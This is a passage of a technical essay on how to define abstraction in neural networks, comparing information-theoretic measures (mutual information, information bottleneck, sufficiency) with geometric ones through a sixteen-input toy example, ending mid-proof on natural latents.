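# Defining abstraction in neural networks with information theory and representational geometry

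## What a definition of abstraction has to capture

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations in the layer below. Researchers often find that early layers in trained networks respond to local details such as edges, while later layers respond to general properties such as the presence of a dog. They call the later features more abstract but disagree on what that means. Depending on the researcher, an abstract feature is one that leaves out detail, recurs across many situations, has a layout that lets a simple rule carry over to new cases, or plays a certain causal role in the network's computation.

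Most attempts to define abstraction exactly use either information theory or representational geometry. Information theory measures, in bits, how much a layer's activations reveal about the input. Representational geometry treats those activations as the coordinates of a point and studies how the points for different inputs are positioned relative to one another. An example with only sixteen inputs shows how the two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of layers.

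### Keeping what matters, dropping the rest

The everyday idea of abstraction comes from summaries. A physicist who models a mass rolling along a frictionless plane keeps a handful of numbers and ignores trillions of atoms. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) uses this example to illustrate two features of the everyday idea. An abstraction compresses, and it leaves out only details that are irrelevant to the questions at hand.

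Other accounts emphasize what cases have in common. *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary by researchers from several disciplines, defines abstraction as forming general ideas by extracting similarities from experience, language or other concepts. Its authors all endorsed this wording, which does not mention loss. *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* cites two definitions from Burgoon and colleagues, who describe abstraction as a process of information reduction when surveying the literature, but define it for their own study as identifying the invariant central characteristics of a thing. These definitions are not equivalent, because it is possible to identify what cases share without discarding the information that distinguishes them.

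Deep learning inherited the ambiguity. In their influential review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued that deep networks build abstract concepts out of less abstract ones. They wrote, "More abstract concepts are generally invariant to most local changes of the input." A representation is invariant to a change in the input if it stays the same under that change. Their example is pooling, which merges the responses of neighbouring detectors in an image network so that a small shift of the picture barely changes the result. A property that varies from input to input, such as position or lighting, is called a factor, and a factor that is irrelevant to the chosen task is called a nuisance. On this view, a network becomes abstract by becoming insensitive to nuisances.

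But the same review warns against taking invariance too far. Bengio and colleagues distinguish invariant features, which lose sensitivity to some factors, from disentangled features, which separate the factors and keep them. They favor disentangling because nobody can be sure in advance which factors will matter, and one set of features may have to serve several tasks with different nuisance factors. They therefore recommend "discarding as little information about the data as is practical." *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021), a review of brain recordings and artificial networks, likewise stresses that a representation can achieve abstraction without simply discarding the other variables.

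### Bits, points and flat boundaries

X is the input, and the activation vector Z is the list of all activations that a layer produces for X. Z is the layer's representation of X. It is a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer, so a layer with three units gives a point in three-dimensional space.

A linear classifier sorts such points into two groups. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold, so the boundary between the two groups is always flat. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers to every layer of a trained network to see how easily the right category could be predicted from each layer's activations.

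Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable with probabilities p(x) it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which comes to 1 bit for a fair coin and 4 bits for sixteen equally likely inputs. Mutual information is the reduction in that uncertainty once Z is known:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

When the layer computes Z from X without noise, the mutual information I(X;Z) equals H(Z). If all the distinct points are equally likely, H(Z) is the logarithm of the number of points.

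By the data processing inequality, if a layer Y depends on the input X, and the next layer Z depends only on Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Z can preserve or lose the information Y carries about the input, but cannot add to it.

Alain and Bengio pointed out that this looks odd next to their results. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their linear classifiers fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output, although no layer could hold more information about the category than the layer before it. They compare a photograph of a lion with a dump of the file's raw code. A person on the savannah could use only the photograph in time. They conclude, "Computational convenience matters. Not just entropy." *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) similarly observes that the true information about a label can fall from layer to layer while a linear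 classifier's estimate of it rises, because the remaining information becomes easier to separate with a flat boundary.

### Four codes for the same sixteen inputs

Suppose every input shows one object with a shape (square or circle), a colour (red or blue) and one of four positions. All combinations are equally likely, so the factors are independent and an input carries 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 bits. Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses the same two binary factors to study how abstraction develops during training.

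Code A has a single unit with activation s, so it encodes only the shape. Code B has two units, (s, c), which puts the four combinations of shape and colour on the corners of a square. Code C has four units, one for each combination, and exactly one is active for each input: (1,0,0,0) for a red square, (0,1,0,0) for a red circle, (0,0,1,0) for a blue square and (0,0,0,1) for a blue circle. These vectors, called one-hot, are all equally far apart, so they form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Code D has six units: s, c and a one-hot group of four for the position.

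Now train a linear classifier to tell squares from circles using red objects only, and test it on blue ones.

| Code | Activation vector | Distinct points | I(X;Z) | Accuracy on blue objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | s | 2 | 1 bit | 100% |
| B | s, c | 4 | 2 bits | 100% |
| C | one unit per shape-colour pair | 4 | 2 bits | 50% |
| D | s, c, one unit per position | 16 | 4 bits | 100% |

In code B the red square sits at (1, 1) and the red circle at (−1, 1). The classifier learns to use the first coordinate, and since the blue objects differ along that same coordinate, it classifies both correctly. In code C the classifier learns the weights (1, −1, 0, 0). The last two units are inactive for every red object, so training leaves their weights at zero. Both blue objects then receive the same score, so the classifier gives them the same label whatever the threshold, which is right for one and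 wrong for the other. Random starting weights would do no better on average.

Codes B and C carry the same 2 bits about the same two factors. An ordinary probe would not distinguish them either, because a classifier trained on all four combinations can read shape from code C with weights (1, −1, 1, −1). The difference appears only when some combinations are missing from training.

Code C, however, lets a linear classifier pick out "red square or blue circle", a grouping called exclusive or (XOR). No linear classifier can do this in code B, where the four objects sit at the corners of a square. The red square and blue circle are at opposite corners, so the average of their scores is the score at the centre. The other two objects are also at opposite corners, so their scores have the same average. Separating the two pairs would require these averages to fall on different sides of the threshold,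 which is impossible because they are equal.

The contrast comes from neuroscience. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in monkeys that switched between two sets of rules. They call a variable abstract when a linear classifier for it works in conditions absent from its training, a test known as cross-condition generalization. They compared three possible arrangements of the activity. If the points form tight clusters, one variable transfers to new conditions but the others are lost, as in code A. If the points form a square, two variables transfer. If they lie at random places, a linear classifier can read every grouping but none transfers, as in code C. Abstraction on this account depends on how the activity is arranged, "not just what information is represented."

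A, B and D do equally well on that test for shape. Changing a circle into a square always moves the activation vector by 2 along the first coordinate, whatever the colour or position, so the shape directions in different contexts are parallel. Yet A keeps 1 bit about the input, B keeps 2 and D keeps all 4. If abstraction means discarding detail, A is abstract and D is hardly abstract at all, whereas by Bernardi and colleagues' test they are equally abstract with respect to shape.

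### Why bits and directions come apart

The example works because mutual information does not change under any invertible relabelling of the activations. The proof applies the data processing inequality twice. For any function g, g(Z) depends only on Z, so I(X;g(Z)) ≤ I(X;Z). If g is invertible, Z can also be recovered from g(Z), so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;g(Z)), and the two are equal. The proof does not require g to preserve distances, directions or neighbourhoods.

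The four shape-colour pairs can be assigned to the corners of the square in 24 ways. All 24 use the same four points and keep the same 2 bits, but they differ in how well a classifier for shape transfers from red objects to blue ones. In 8 of them, shape and colour each have their own axis, as in code B, and the classifier transfers perfectly. In another 8, the two red objects sit at opposite corners, and the classifier does no better than chance on blue objects. In the last 8, the two square objects sit at opposite corners, and the classifier labels every blue object wrongly.

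Code C fits the same pattern. Up to a shift, a rotation and a change of scale, its tetrahedron is code B with the product s·c added as a third coordinate. Shape and colour determine this product, so it adds no information. But it tilts the shape direction one way for red objects and the other way for blue ones, so that the two directions are at right angles.

Researchers in the information-theoretic tradition have always known about this invariance, and some count it as an advantage. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treat a whole layer as one random variable so that two networks whose units encode different features can count as equivalent. They also concede that the invariance "comes with a high cost." Mutual information stays the same under a random shuffle of the input patterns, so on its own it cannot distinguish a simple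 rule from a very complicated one. They address this by adding noise. If the label becomes less certain near the boundary between two categories, the probabilities begin to reflect distance. This helps with complexity, but it doesn't distinguish the 24 assignments in the square example. With equal noise added to each assignment, I(X;Z) is still the same for all of them, because the four noisy points are the same.

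In real networks too, a linear classifier's accuracy can change even when no information is gained or lost. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, trained image encoders on the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits. The encoders were invertible by design, so training could not change the information that the two encoded halves shared. Yet a linear classifier identified digits more accurately from the encoded top half than from its raw pixels, which gave about 85% accuracy. They then trained an encoder with the same architecture to make the classifier's task as hard as possible, and accuracy fell below the raw-pixel level, again with no information lost. They also point out that a lossless file format such as PNG preserves everything in an image, but few people would expect a linear classifier to do well on the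 compressed bits.

Conversely, the geometry of the shape direction does not determine how many bits a layer keeps. If code A gains any number of units that respond only to colour and position, the step from circle to square remains 2 along the first coordinate and 0 along all the others. Yet the layer may keep anything from 1 to 4 bits, depending on the added units. Measures of the whole cloud of points, such as the number of dimensions it fills, do not determine the number of bits either. Code B fills two dimensions and code C fills three, but both keep 2 bits.

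Shani (2026) reaches a similar view in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, a broader survey that rates ten mathematical frameworks on thirteen operations that people and machines perform with concepts. Geometry and information theory both receive the top rating for discrimination and learning. Geometry also receives it for similarity, analogy and categorization, and information theory for abstraction and communication, though Shani calls information theory "largely agnostic about the internal organization" of concepts. Neither receives the top rating for generalization or composition, and none of the ten frameworks receives it for all thirteen operations.

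These ratings are Shani's own judgments and depend on how each operation is defined. Shani defines abstraction as extracting what holds across instances while discarding incidental detail, so a theory of compression is almost certain to score well on it. Shani lists extending a concept to new instances as a separate operation, generalization, but Bernardi and colleagues define an abstract variable by that ability. Geometry would earn the top rating for abstraction under their definition. Shani also tested nine of the frameworks on sorting everyday items into human categories. The geometric method matched people's choices for 61% of items and the information-theoretic one for 54%, but Shani doesn't treat the scores as a ranking because the methods relied on different resources and covered different items. The survey is better evidence that each framework leaves something out than that either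 one is the right definition of abstraction.

### What to ask of a definition

A useful definition should state what a representation is abstract relative to. Millidge uses a set of queries, and defines the "leakiness" of an abstraction as the average divergence between the true answers and those one would give from the summary while assuming as little as possible about what it leaves out. In the example, code A leaks nothing on questions about shape, 1 bit on questions about colour and 2 bits on questions about position. B and C leak only the 2 bits about position, and D leaks nothing. By leakage alone D would be the best abstraction possible, so Millidge also asks that the summary be much smaller than the system. A geometric definition needs two reference points, the factor in question and the range of contexts over which its direction should hold, because shape could transfer across colours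 but not across positions.

The definition should also allow degrees, since trained networks rarely form a perfect square or tetrahedron. Yang and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes and found that the alignment of its concept directions rose and fell during training, then levelled off well short of perfect. The codes can reproduce such intermediate cases if each combination has the coordinates (s, c, t·s·c), where t runs from 0 for code B to 1 for code C. The representation holds 2 bits at every value of t. A classifier that learns shape from red objects, by taking the direction from the red circle to the red square, gives the blue ones scores of plus or minus 1 − t². Without noise, it classifies them correctly for any t below 1, but the margin shrinks as t increases, and near t = 1 a small disturbance is enough to cause errors.

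Mutual information is also hard to measure in large networks. In the example, the probabilities are known and one can count points, but in a network with thousands of units researchers have to estimate mutual information from samples. Tschannen and colleagues cite a proof that, without assumptions about the distribution, the number of samples needed to guarantee a high value grows exponentially with that value. Transfer tests are much easier to run, but the experimenter must already know the factors and have labels for them, so a test of shape across colours will miss any factor that nobody thought to label.

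Finally, a definition should separate the four codes, or give a reason for treating two of them alike. Counting bits doesn't distinguish B from C, and testing transfer doesn't distinguish among A, B and D. Reporting both numbers separates all four, but it is not yet a definition because it doesn't determine how to rank A against D. Code A keeps everything about shape and nothing else, which makes it a minimal sufficient statistic for the shape task. Code D supports that task and every task about colour or position. Which of them is more abstract depends on whether discarding detail is part of abstraction or only one way of achieving it.

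The codes describe a layer's activations but not how the rest of the network uses them, so they cannot settle whether a feature must also play a causal role. For example, a layer might have code D, with a clean axis for shape, even if the network never uses that axis to produce its answers.

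## Abstraction as discarded information

If abstraction partly means discarding detail, code A is more abstract than code D. On this view, a representation is more abstract the less information it keeps beyond what some task needs. The definition has to include a task because otherwise the most abstract layer would be one that produces the same activations for every input.

### Enough for the task and no more

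Let Y be the thing to predict, such as the object's shape. The activations Z depend on Y only through the input X, so by the data processing inequality I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y). Z is sufficient for Y when the two are equal:

I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y).

Someone who knows a sufficient Z would learn nothing more about Y from the input. Fisher introduced sufficient statistics in 1922, as *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) recounts, and Lehmann and Scheffé later added minimal sufficient statistics.

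Sufficiency cannot define abstraction by itself, because the raw input is sufficient for every task. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a paper on how to recognise probabilistic codes in neural circuits, illustrates this with a "copycat" network that only passes its inputs along but may perform as well as one that has extracted something. The definition therefore needs a second condition, minimality. A sufficient Z is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(X;Z). All four codes are sufficient for shape, but only code A is minimal. One can also test for minimality without calculating mutual information, because a minimal sufficient statistic can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. Shape can be computed from codes B, C and D, but colour cannot be recovered from code A.

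When labels are noisy, the amount of information a representation can discard depends on how the task is scored. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, gives an example in which the input is a number from 0 to 7 together with 16 random bits, 19 bits in all. The label indicates whether the number is at least 4, but it is wrong 20% of the time for even numbers and 10% of the time for odd ones. A model that only has to guess the label needs 1 bit, which indicates whether the number is at least 4. A model that has to give the correct probability needs 2 bits, because it also needs to represent whether the number is even or odd. Neither model needs the other 17 bits. Nikolaou proves that, in general, the minimum information a representation needs to support the best possible performance is the entropy of the best answer. The equation I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) corresponds to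 scoring probabilities, so the smallest representation that satisfies it in this example has 2 bits.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned the two conditions into a trade-off. The theory of lossy compression already described how few bits suffice for a given amount of distortion, but someone had to specify the distortion first, and that choice settles which features count. A transcript of speech, for instance, has far lower entropy than the sound and loses nothing about the words, though it loses a good deal about the speaker. Tishby and colleagues let a second variable Y define what is relevant: the words for one purpose, the speaker's identity for another. They then looked for the encoder, a rule p(z|x) that may involve chance, that minimises

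I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y).

Here β is the number of bits about the input that one is willing to keep in exchange for one bit about Y. At β = 0, no information is worth keeping, so every input maps to the same point. As β grows, finer distinctions between inputs become worth keeping, and in the limit of large β the best Z is a minimal sufficient representation.

Nikolaou's example can illustrate how β affects the choice among three encoders. A constant encoder keeps 0 bits about the input and 0 about the label. An encoder that records only the half keeps 1 bit about the input and 0.3902 bits about the label. One that records both the half and the parity keeps 2 bits and 0.4045 bits, respectively. Of the three, the constant has the lowest score until β reaches about 2.6, and the half alone has the lowest score from there until β reaches about 70. Recording parity lowers the score only above that value,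 because parity adds a whole bit about the input but just 0.014 bits about the label.

Encoders that involve chance fill the gaps between these three. If one plots every possible encoder with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical, the upper edge of the region is the frontier. An encoder on the frontier has as much information about Y as is possible given its information about X. The best encoder for a given β sits where the frontier has slope 1/β, and changing β normally moves it along the curve. Tishby and colleagues say that no point on the curve is the single right one. This suits a theory of abstraction because it allows for degrees of abstraction. Moving left along the frontier means discarding more of the input, with a growing loss of information about Y.

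Their solution also shows which inputs end up together. The best encoder satisfies

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Inputs share a code when they lead to similar predictions about Y, however different they look. (Many later papers attach β to the compression term I(X;Z) instead, which swaps the meanings of large and small β.)

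### Classes of inputs a representation does not distinguish

A representation without noise discards exactly the differences between inputs that produce the same activations. Grouping inputs by their activations gives a partition, meaning that every input belongs to exactly one class. Code A has two classes of eight inputs each, and code D has sixteen classes of one input each. Codes B and C have the same four classes, one for each combination of shape and colour.

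Yu, Mineyev and Varshney (2018), in *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction*, define abstraction this way: "An abstraction is a partition, and vice versa." One abstraction is at a higher level than another if merging classes of the second produces the first. By this rule A is above B and C, which are the same abstraction, and D is at the bottom. Many pairs have no order. Bats can be grouped with dogs as mammals or with eagles as flying animals, and neither grouping is a coarser version of the other. A code for shape alone and a code for colour alone are also unordered, although each keeps 1 bit. Counting bits therefore ranks some abstractions that the partitions leave unranked. When the partitions do rank a pair, the bit count agrees, since merging classes can only lower the entropy.

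Sixteen inputs have more than ten billion partitions, most of them arbitrary. Yu and colleagues use symmetries to pick out reasonable ones. A group is a set of reversible transformations that contains the inverse of each member and the result of doing any two in succession. The orbit of an input is the set of inputs that the group's transformations can turn it into, and the orbits always form a partition. In the example, the group that moves objects among the four positions has four orbits, which are the classes of codes B and C. Adding the transformation that swaps red and blue merges these into two, the classes of code A. Enlarging the group either makes the partition coarser or leaves it unchanged.

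However, symmetry alone does not rule out any partition. Yu and colleagues prove that every partition comes from some group, such as the one generated by all swaps between members of the same class. Restricting the partitions requires choosing which symmetries to consider, such as shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

A function is invariant under a group if it has the same value throughout each orbit. A constant function passes that test trivially. A maximal invariant also has a different value on each orbit, so that

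M(x) = M(x′) if and only if x and x′ are equivalent.

*Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) gives several examples of maximal invariants. The length of a vector is a maximal invariant for rotations about the origin. The number of heads is one for coin tosses whose order does not matter. A hundred fair tosses carry 100 bits of information, but the number of heads carries only about 4.4. A maximal invariant discards everything the symmetry permits and keeps the rest, much as a minimal sufficient representation does for a task.

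### Counting bits about a nuisance

Trained networks seldom ignore a factor completely, so a measure with degrees is more useful in practice. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance N as anything that affects the input but is independent of the label, so that I(N;Y) = 0. Z is invariant to N if I(Z;N) = 0, and a larger value means a larger departure from invariance. Their central result is a bound for any sufficient Z:

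I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The proof is short.

1. The label and the nuisance can affect Z only through X. By the data processing inequality, I(Z;X) ≥ I(Z;Y,N).
2. The chain rule for mutual information splits the right-hand side into I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N).
3. Because N and Y are independent, I(Z;Y|N) equals the information that Z and N jointly hold about Y. That is at least I(Z;Y).
4. Since Z is sufficient, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Substituting this and rearranging gives the bound.

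Z carries I(Z;X) bits about X. The task requires I(X;Y) of them, so Z can carry at most I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) bits about a nuisance. For the four codes, let the label Y be shape, so that I(X;Y) = 1 bit, and let the nuisance N be colour and position together.

| Code | I(Z;X) | Bound on I(Z;N) | Actual I(Z;N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| B | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| C | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
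| D | 4 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The bound explains why minimal sufficient representations are invariant to nuisances. When the input determines the label, a minimal sufficient representation holds exactly I(X;Y) bits, so the right-hand side is zero and Z cannot carry information about any nuisance. This includes nuisances that nobody has named or labelled, which is an advantage over testing factors one at a time. Conversely, Achille and Soatto show that some nuisance always reaches the bound to within a residual of at most H(Y|X). When the input determines the label, this residual is zero, so a sufficient representation that holds more than I(X;Y) bits must be sensitive to some nuisance.

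Nikolaou's example shows that the link between minimality and insensitivity to nuisances is looser when labels are noisy. Each label is as likely for even numbers as for odd ones, so parity is a nuisance by Achille and Soatto's definition. Yet every sufficient representation must include parity, because the label's reliability depends on it. The minimal sufficient representation therefore still carries a full bit of information about this nuisance, and is only as insensitive to it as a sufficient representation can be.

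Achille and Soatto also conclude that designing a network with a narrow or noisy stage, which restricts what passes from one layer to the next, tightens the limit on nuisance information as long as the later layer is still sufficient. Pooling and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, can both have this effect. Whether ordinary training compresses information in this way is a separate, empirical question.

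### The same idea in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a related problem when they claim that a pattern of brain activity represents a face or a direction of motion. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence for such claims into four kinds. Let s be the feature of interest, r the neural response and n the other features.

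- Sensitivity is I(s;r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
- Specificity is I(s;r)/H(r), the share of the response's variability that concerns the feature.
- Invariance is 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s). It equals 1 when, with s held fixed, the other features account for none of the remaining variability.
- Functionality means that later processes use the response as a source of information about s. It is a causal property, and Pohl and colleagues say that no information measure is enough to establish it.

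All four codes have a sensitivity to shape of 1. Their specificities are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, so specificity ranks them in the same order as the number of discarded bits does. Sensitivity and specificity have the same numerator and differ only in their denominators. Pohl and colleagues note that sensitivity cannot increase along a processing chain, while specificity for complex features tends to rise in later areas of the brain, which is close to the everyday idea of increasing abstraction.

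Their invariance measure differs from I(Z;N) because it holds s fixed. Suppose the feature s is the ripeness of an apple, and red apples tend to be ripe. Any response to ripeness will then correlate with colour, and I(Z;N) would count that correlation as a failure of invariance. Achille and Soatto avoid this problem by requiring nuisances to be independent of the label, but this is often untrue of natural data.

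The measure suits noisy neurons better than noise-free codes. If n covers both colour and position, B and D each have an invariance of 0, because n explains all the variability left once shape is fixed. Yet D keeps three bits of information about colour and position, and B keeps only one. For code A, no variability remains, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Pohl and colleagues also caution that the results depend on which features an experiment includes. If ripe apples are always red and the experiment doesn't vary colour separately, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness.

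### Answering a set of questions

A single label is a narrow idea of a task. Millidge defines an abstraction as a small set of summary variables that can answer a chosen set of queries about a system. The leakiness of a summary a, averaged over the queries Q, compares the answers from the real system p(x) with those from a reconstruction m(a), the distribution over states of the system that has the highest entropy among those compatible with a:

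L(x,a) = Σ p(Q) D[Q(p(x)) ‖ Q(m(a))].

An abstraction is perfect for a set of queries if L = 0. Millidge shows that the summary then has as much information about the answers as the system itself, which is sufficiency again, with queries in place of labels. The hardest query is reconstructing the whole system, since no other query requires more information. For this query, Millidge's method reduces to ordinary maximum-likelihood statistics. If a query's answer doesn't depend on its input, every summary is perfect for it.

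The two accounts can give different values for how much information an imperfect summary loses. Suppose 90% of the objects were red. Someone who knew this and saw only code A would have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about colour. But the highest-entropy reconstruction makes red and blue equally likely, so the leakage is one bit. The values differ because Millidge's score uses a reconstruction based on the summary alone, while mutual information allows the best possible use of background statistics.

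Millidge's notion is also broader than a partition. A frictionless plane, for example, is a model that wrongly sets friction to zero but still gives good answers to questions that friction hardly affects, rather than a coarser description of a real plane. Millidge also uses "small" to refer to the number of variables, not the number of bits, whereas Achille and Soatto say that a minimal representation need not have few dimensions.

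### Abstract relative to what?

All these definitions make abstractness relative to the task. Code A is minimal for shape but useless for colour, and a code for colour alone is the reverse. It seems odd to call abstractness a property of a layer if that layer can be more abstract than another for one task and less abstract for the next.

One answer is to accept that this definition of abstraction is relative, as the geometric test is too. Tishby and colleagues argue that finding a relevant summary is not a well-posed problem until someone says what is relevant.

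Dubois and colleagues specify which changes to the input should not matter, rather than naming a task, and then consider every task whose answer those changes leave the same. They prove that a representation good enough for all of these tasks at once needs exactly H(M(X)) bits, where M is a maximal invariant. If position is irrelevant in the example, the representation needs 2 bits, regardless of which questions about shape and colour it must answer. They also used the theory to build an image compressor that, without training on the test datasets, needed over 1,000 times fewer bits than JPEG on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with no loss of classification performance.

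This is a substantial improvement, because people often know which changes are irrelevant long before they know every future task. But the definition is still relative, because somebody has to choose the changes. For example, rotation is harmless in many photographs, but orientation in a medical scan can matter for the diagnosis.

Millidge hopes that the system itself determines which information an abstraction should keep. When many parts of a system interact, most of the microscopic detail averages out, and a few aggregate quantities, such as the average energy of a gas, are enough to answer many questions. Such "natural" abstractions would depend very little on which questions we ask. Millidge presents the argument as an intuitive sketch, and it applies best to systems with many interacting parts. It provides no reason to keep shape rather than colour when abstracting from a picture of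 one object.

### The bare label

For a single classification task without noise, the minimal sufficient representation is the label itself. A network's final answer, such as "dog", would then be its most abstract feature. This seems wrong if an abstraction is supposed to help with new problems, since a list of labels contains nothing that could transfer to them.

By this standard, a code can be abstract even if its label is an arbitrary grouping. A single unit that is +1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for everything else keeps 1 bit and is minimal and sufficient for naming that grouping. It is therefore as abstract for that task as code A is for shape.

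Discarding information may also cause practical problems. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) consider classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as medical scans. The features that mark an image as a scan are the same throughout training and do not help distinguish one diagnosis from another. They prove that a minimal sufficient representation holds no information about such features, provided these are independent of the features that determine the class. A network with such a representation should have trouble detecting images that are not scans. In their experiments, with the threshold set to accept 95% of genuine inputs, models trained on medical images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits. Across their single-domain datasets, a ResNet fine-tuned on the narrow task wrongly accepted 38.9% of images from other domains. A detector that used a broadly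 pretrained network without fine-tuning wrongly accepted 0.9% of those images, but 79.7% of images from unfamiliar classes within the domain.

These results fit the theory but do not prove that the information was gone, because detection could also have failed if the information was there in a form the detector could not use. Successful detection gives a lower bound on the information in a representation.

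Defenders of the view can reply that the minimal representation is just the label only because the task is unreasonably narrow. If the tasks include both shape and colour, the minimal sufficient representation has the four classes of codes B and C, and adding more tasks would require more classes. Another reply uses Nikolaou's result that when labels are uncertain, the minimal representation is the full set of class probabilities. This is richer than a single label because it can record that a dog is probably a border collie but might be a golden retriever. However, the second reply works only where the labels really are uncertain. The first makes the representation depend mostly on which tasks someone chooses, and discarding information cannot make a grouping worthwhile if the task that defines it is not.

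### When the input settles the label

The last objection concerns the bottleneck. In many datasets each picture has exactly one correct label, so Y is a function of X. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the frontier then consists of two straight pieces. It rises with slope 1 from the origin to the point where I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) both equal H(Y), which a copy of the label achieves, and is flat from there on.

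On such a frontier, adjusting β no longer lets us single out an intermediate degree of compression, although such degrees exist. With shape as the label, the bottleneck scores are 0 for a constant, 1 − β for code A, 2 − β for B and C, and 4 − β for D. Code A has the lowest score for every β above 1, and the constant does for every β below 1. At β = 1, all points on the sloping piece tie for the lowest score.

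A trivial encoder can also reach every point on the sloping piece. Let Z be a copy of the label with probability α and a blank otherwise, with α ranging from 0 to 1. This encoder compresses by discarding information at random, without merging similar cases, and the two information values can't be used to distinguish it from an encoder that groups collies with retrievers.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a network with a noisy layer of two units. The usual objective produced only three kinds of solution on the frontier: no compression, one tight cluster per digit, and total collapse. They then penalised the square of I(X;Z), which makes the optimum unique at each setting. This recovered the points in between, and the number of clusters fell from ten to six, three and then one as the penalty grew. But the clusters had no evident meaning.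 One three-cluster solution gave 1 and 7 a cluster each and grouped the other eight digits together, and other runs at the same setting produced different groupings.

The squared penalty solves only the problem that β cannot trace the frontier. Anyone who wants just the minimal sufficient representation does not need it, because that representation lies at the corner, which Kolchinsky and colleagues point out the ordinary objective finds reliably. A little noise in the labels does not change much, because the frontier stays close to the two straight pieces. The arbitrary clusters are a more serious problem for anyone who hoped that moving down the frontier would lead from "collie" to "dog" to "animal". Unrelated class labels carry no information about which classes are alike, so a measure based only on those labels does not favor merging similar classes.

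If a network classifies its training data without error, its last hidden layer has all H(Y) bits of information about the label, and by the data processing inequality so does every earlier layer. Later layers can then be more abstract only by keeping less information about the input. When Kolchinsky and colleagues trained the MNIST network with no penalty on I(X;Z), the two-unit layer still held information about the images that was irrelevant to the digit.

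## Abstraction as what stays the same across parts, models and data

The definitions so far require someone to choose a task, a set of questions or a group of harmless changes. Two recent proposals try to avoid that choice. The first is to look for variables that an observer could recover from any of several separate parts of a system. The second is to work out what pattern of activity a layer would settle into if the training data kept growing more varied.

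### Natural latents

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity, such as the bias of a coin, that a statistical model includes to explain the observations. Two models can make identical predictions with different latent variables, so agreement on predictions doesn't guarantee shared concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one model's latent variables are guaranteed to be expressible in terms of another's. Their answer depends on two conditions that relate a latent variable Λ to the parts X₁, …, Xₙ of a system.

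- Mediation: the parts are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ|Λ) = Π P(Xᵢ|Λ). Anything that one part reveals about another goes through Λ.
- Redundancy: each part is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every i.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Real systems rarely meet them exactly, so each condition also has an approximate form with a permitted error in bits:

D[P(Λ,X) ‖ P(Λ) Π P(Xᵢ|Λ)] ≤ ε_med and H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red for every i.

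With two parts, the first error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information that the parts still share once Λ is known.

To apply this to the sixteen inputs, suppose X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of the same object. Its shape and colour are the same in both, but its position in the second is independent of its position in the first. Each code, computed from the first photograph, is then a candidate for Λ.

| Candidate | Bits the photographs still share once it is known | Bits of it missing from the second photograph |
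|---|---|---|
| Code A (shape) | 1 | 0 |
| Codes B and C (shape and colour) | 0 | 0 |
| Code D (shape, colour and position) | 0 | 2 |

Only B and C are natural latents. Code A leaves out the colour, which the photographs have in common, and code D includes a position that the second photograph does not reveal. This result doesn't require specifying a task. But if the second photograph were black and white, the two would share only the shape, and code A would be the natural latent. The choice of parts therefore partly determines which codes qualify, as the choice of task did before.

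### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem is that if a variable Λ mediates between the parts, and each part alone determines another variable Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′. This is because both parts contain Λ′, and everything they share goes through Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams. For two parts, a short calculation gives the same result, including the errors. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the redundancy errors H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂).

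1. The uncertainty about Λ′ splits in two: H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁). The last term is at most ε₁, because X₁ nearly determines Λ′.
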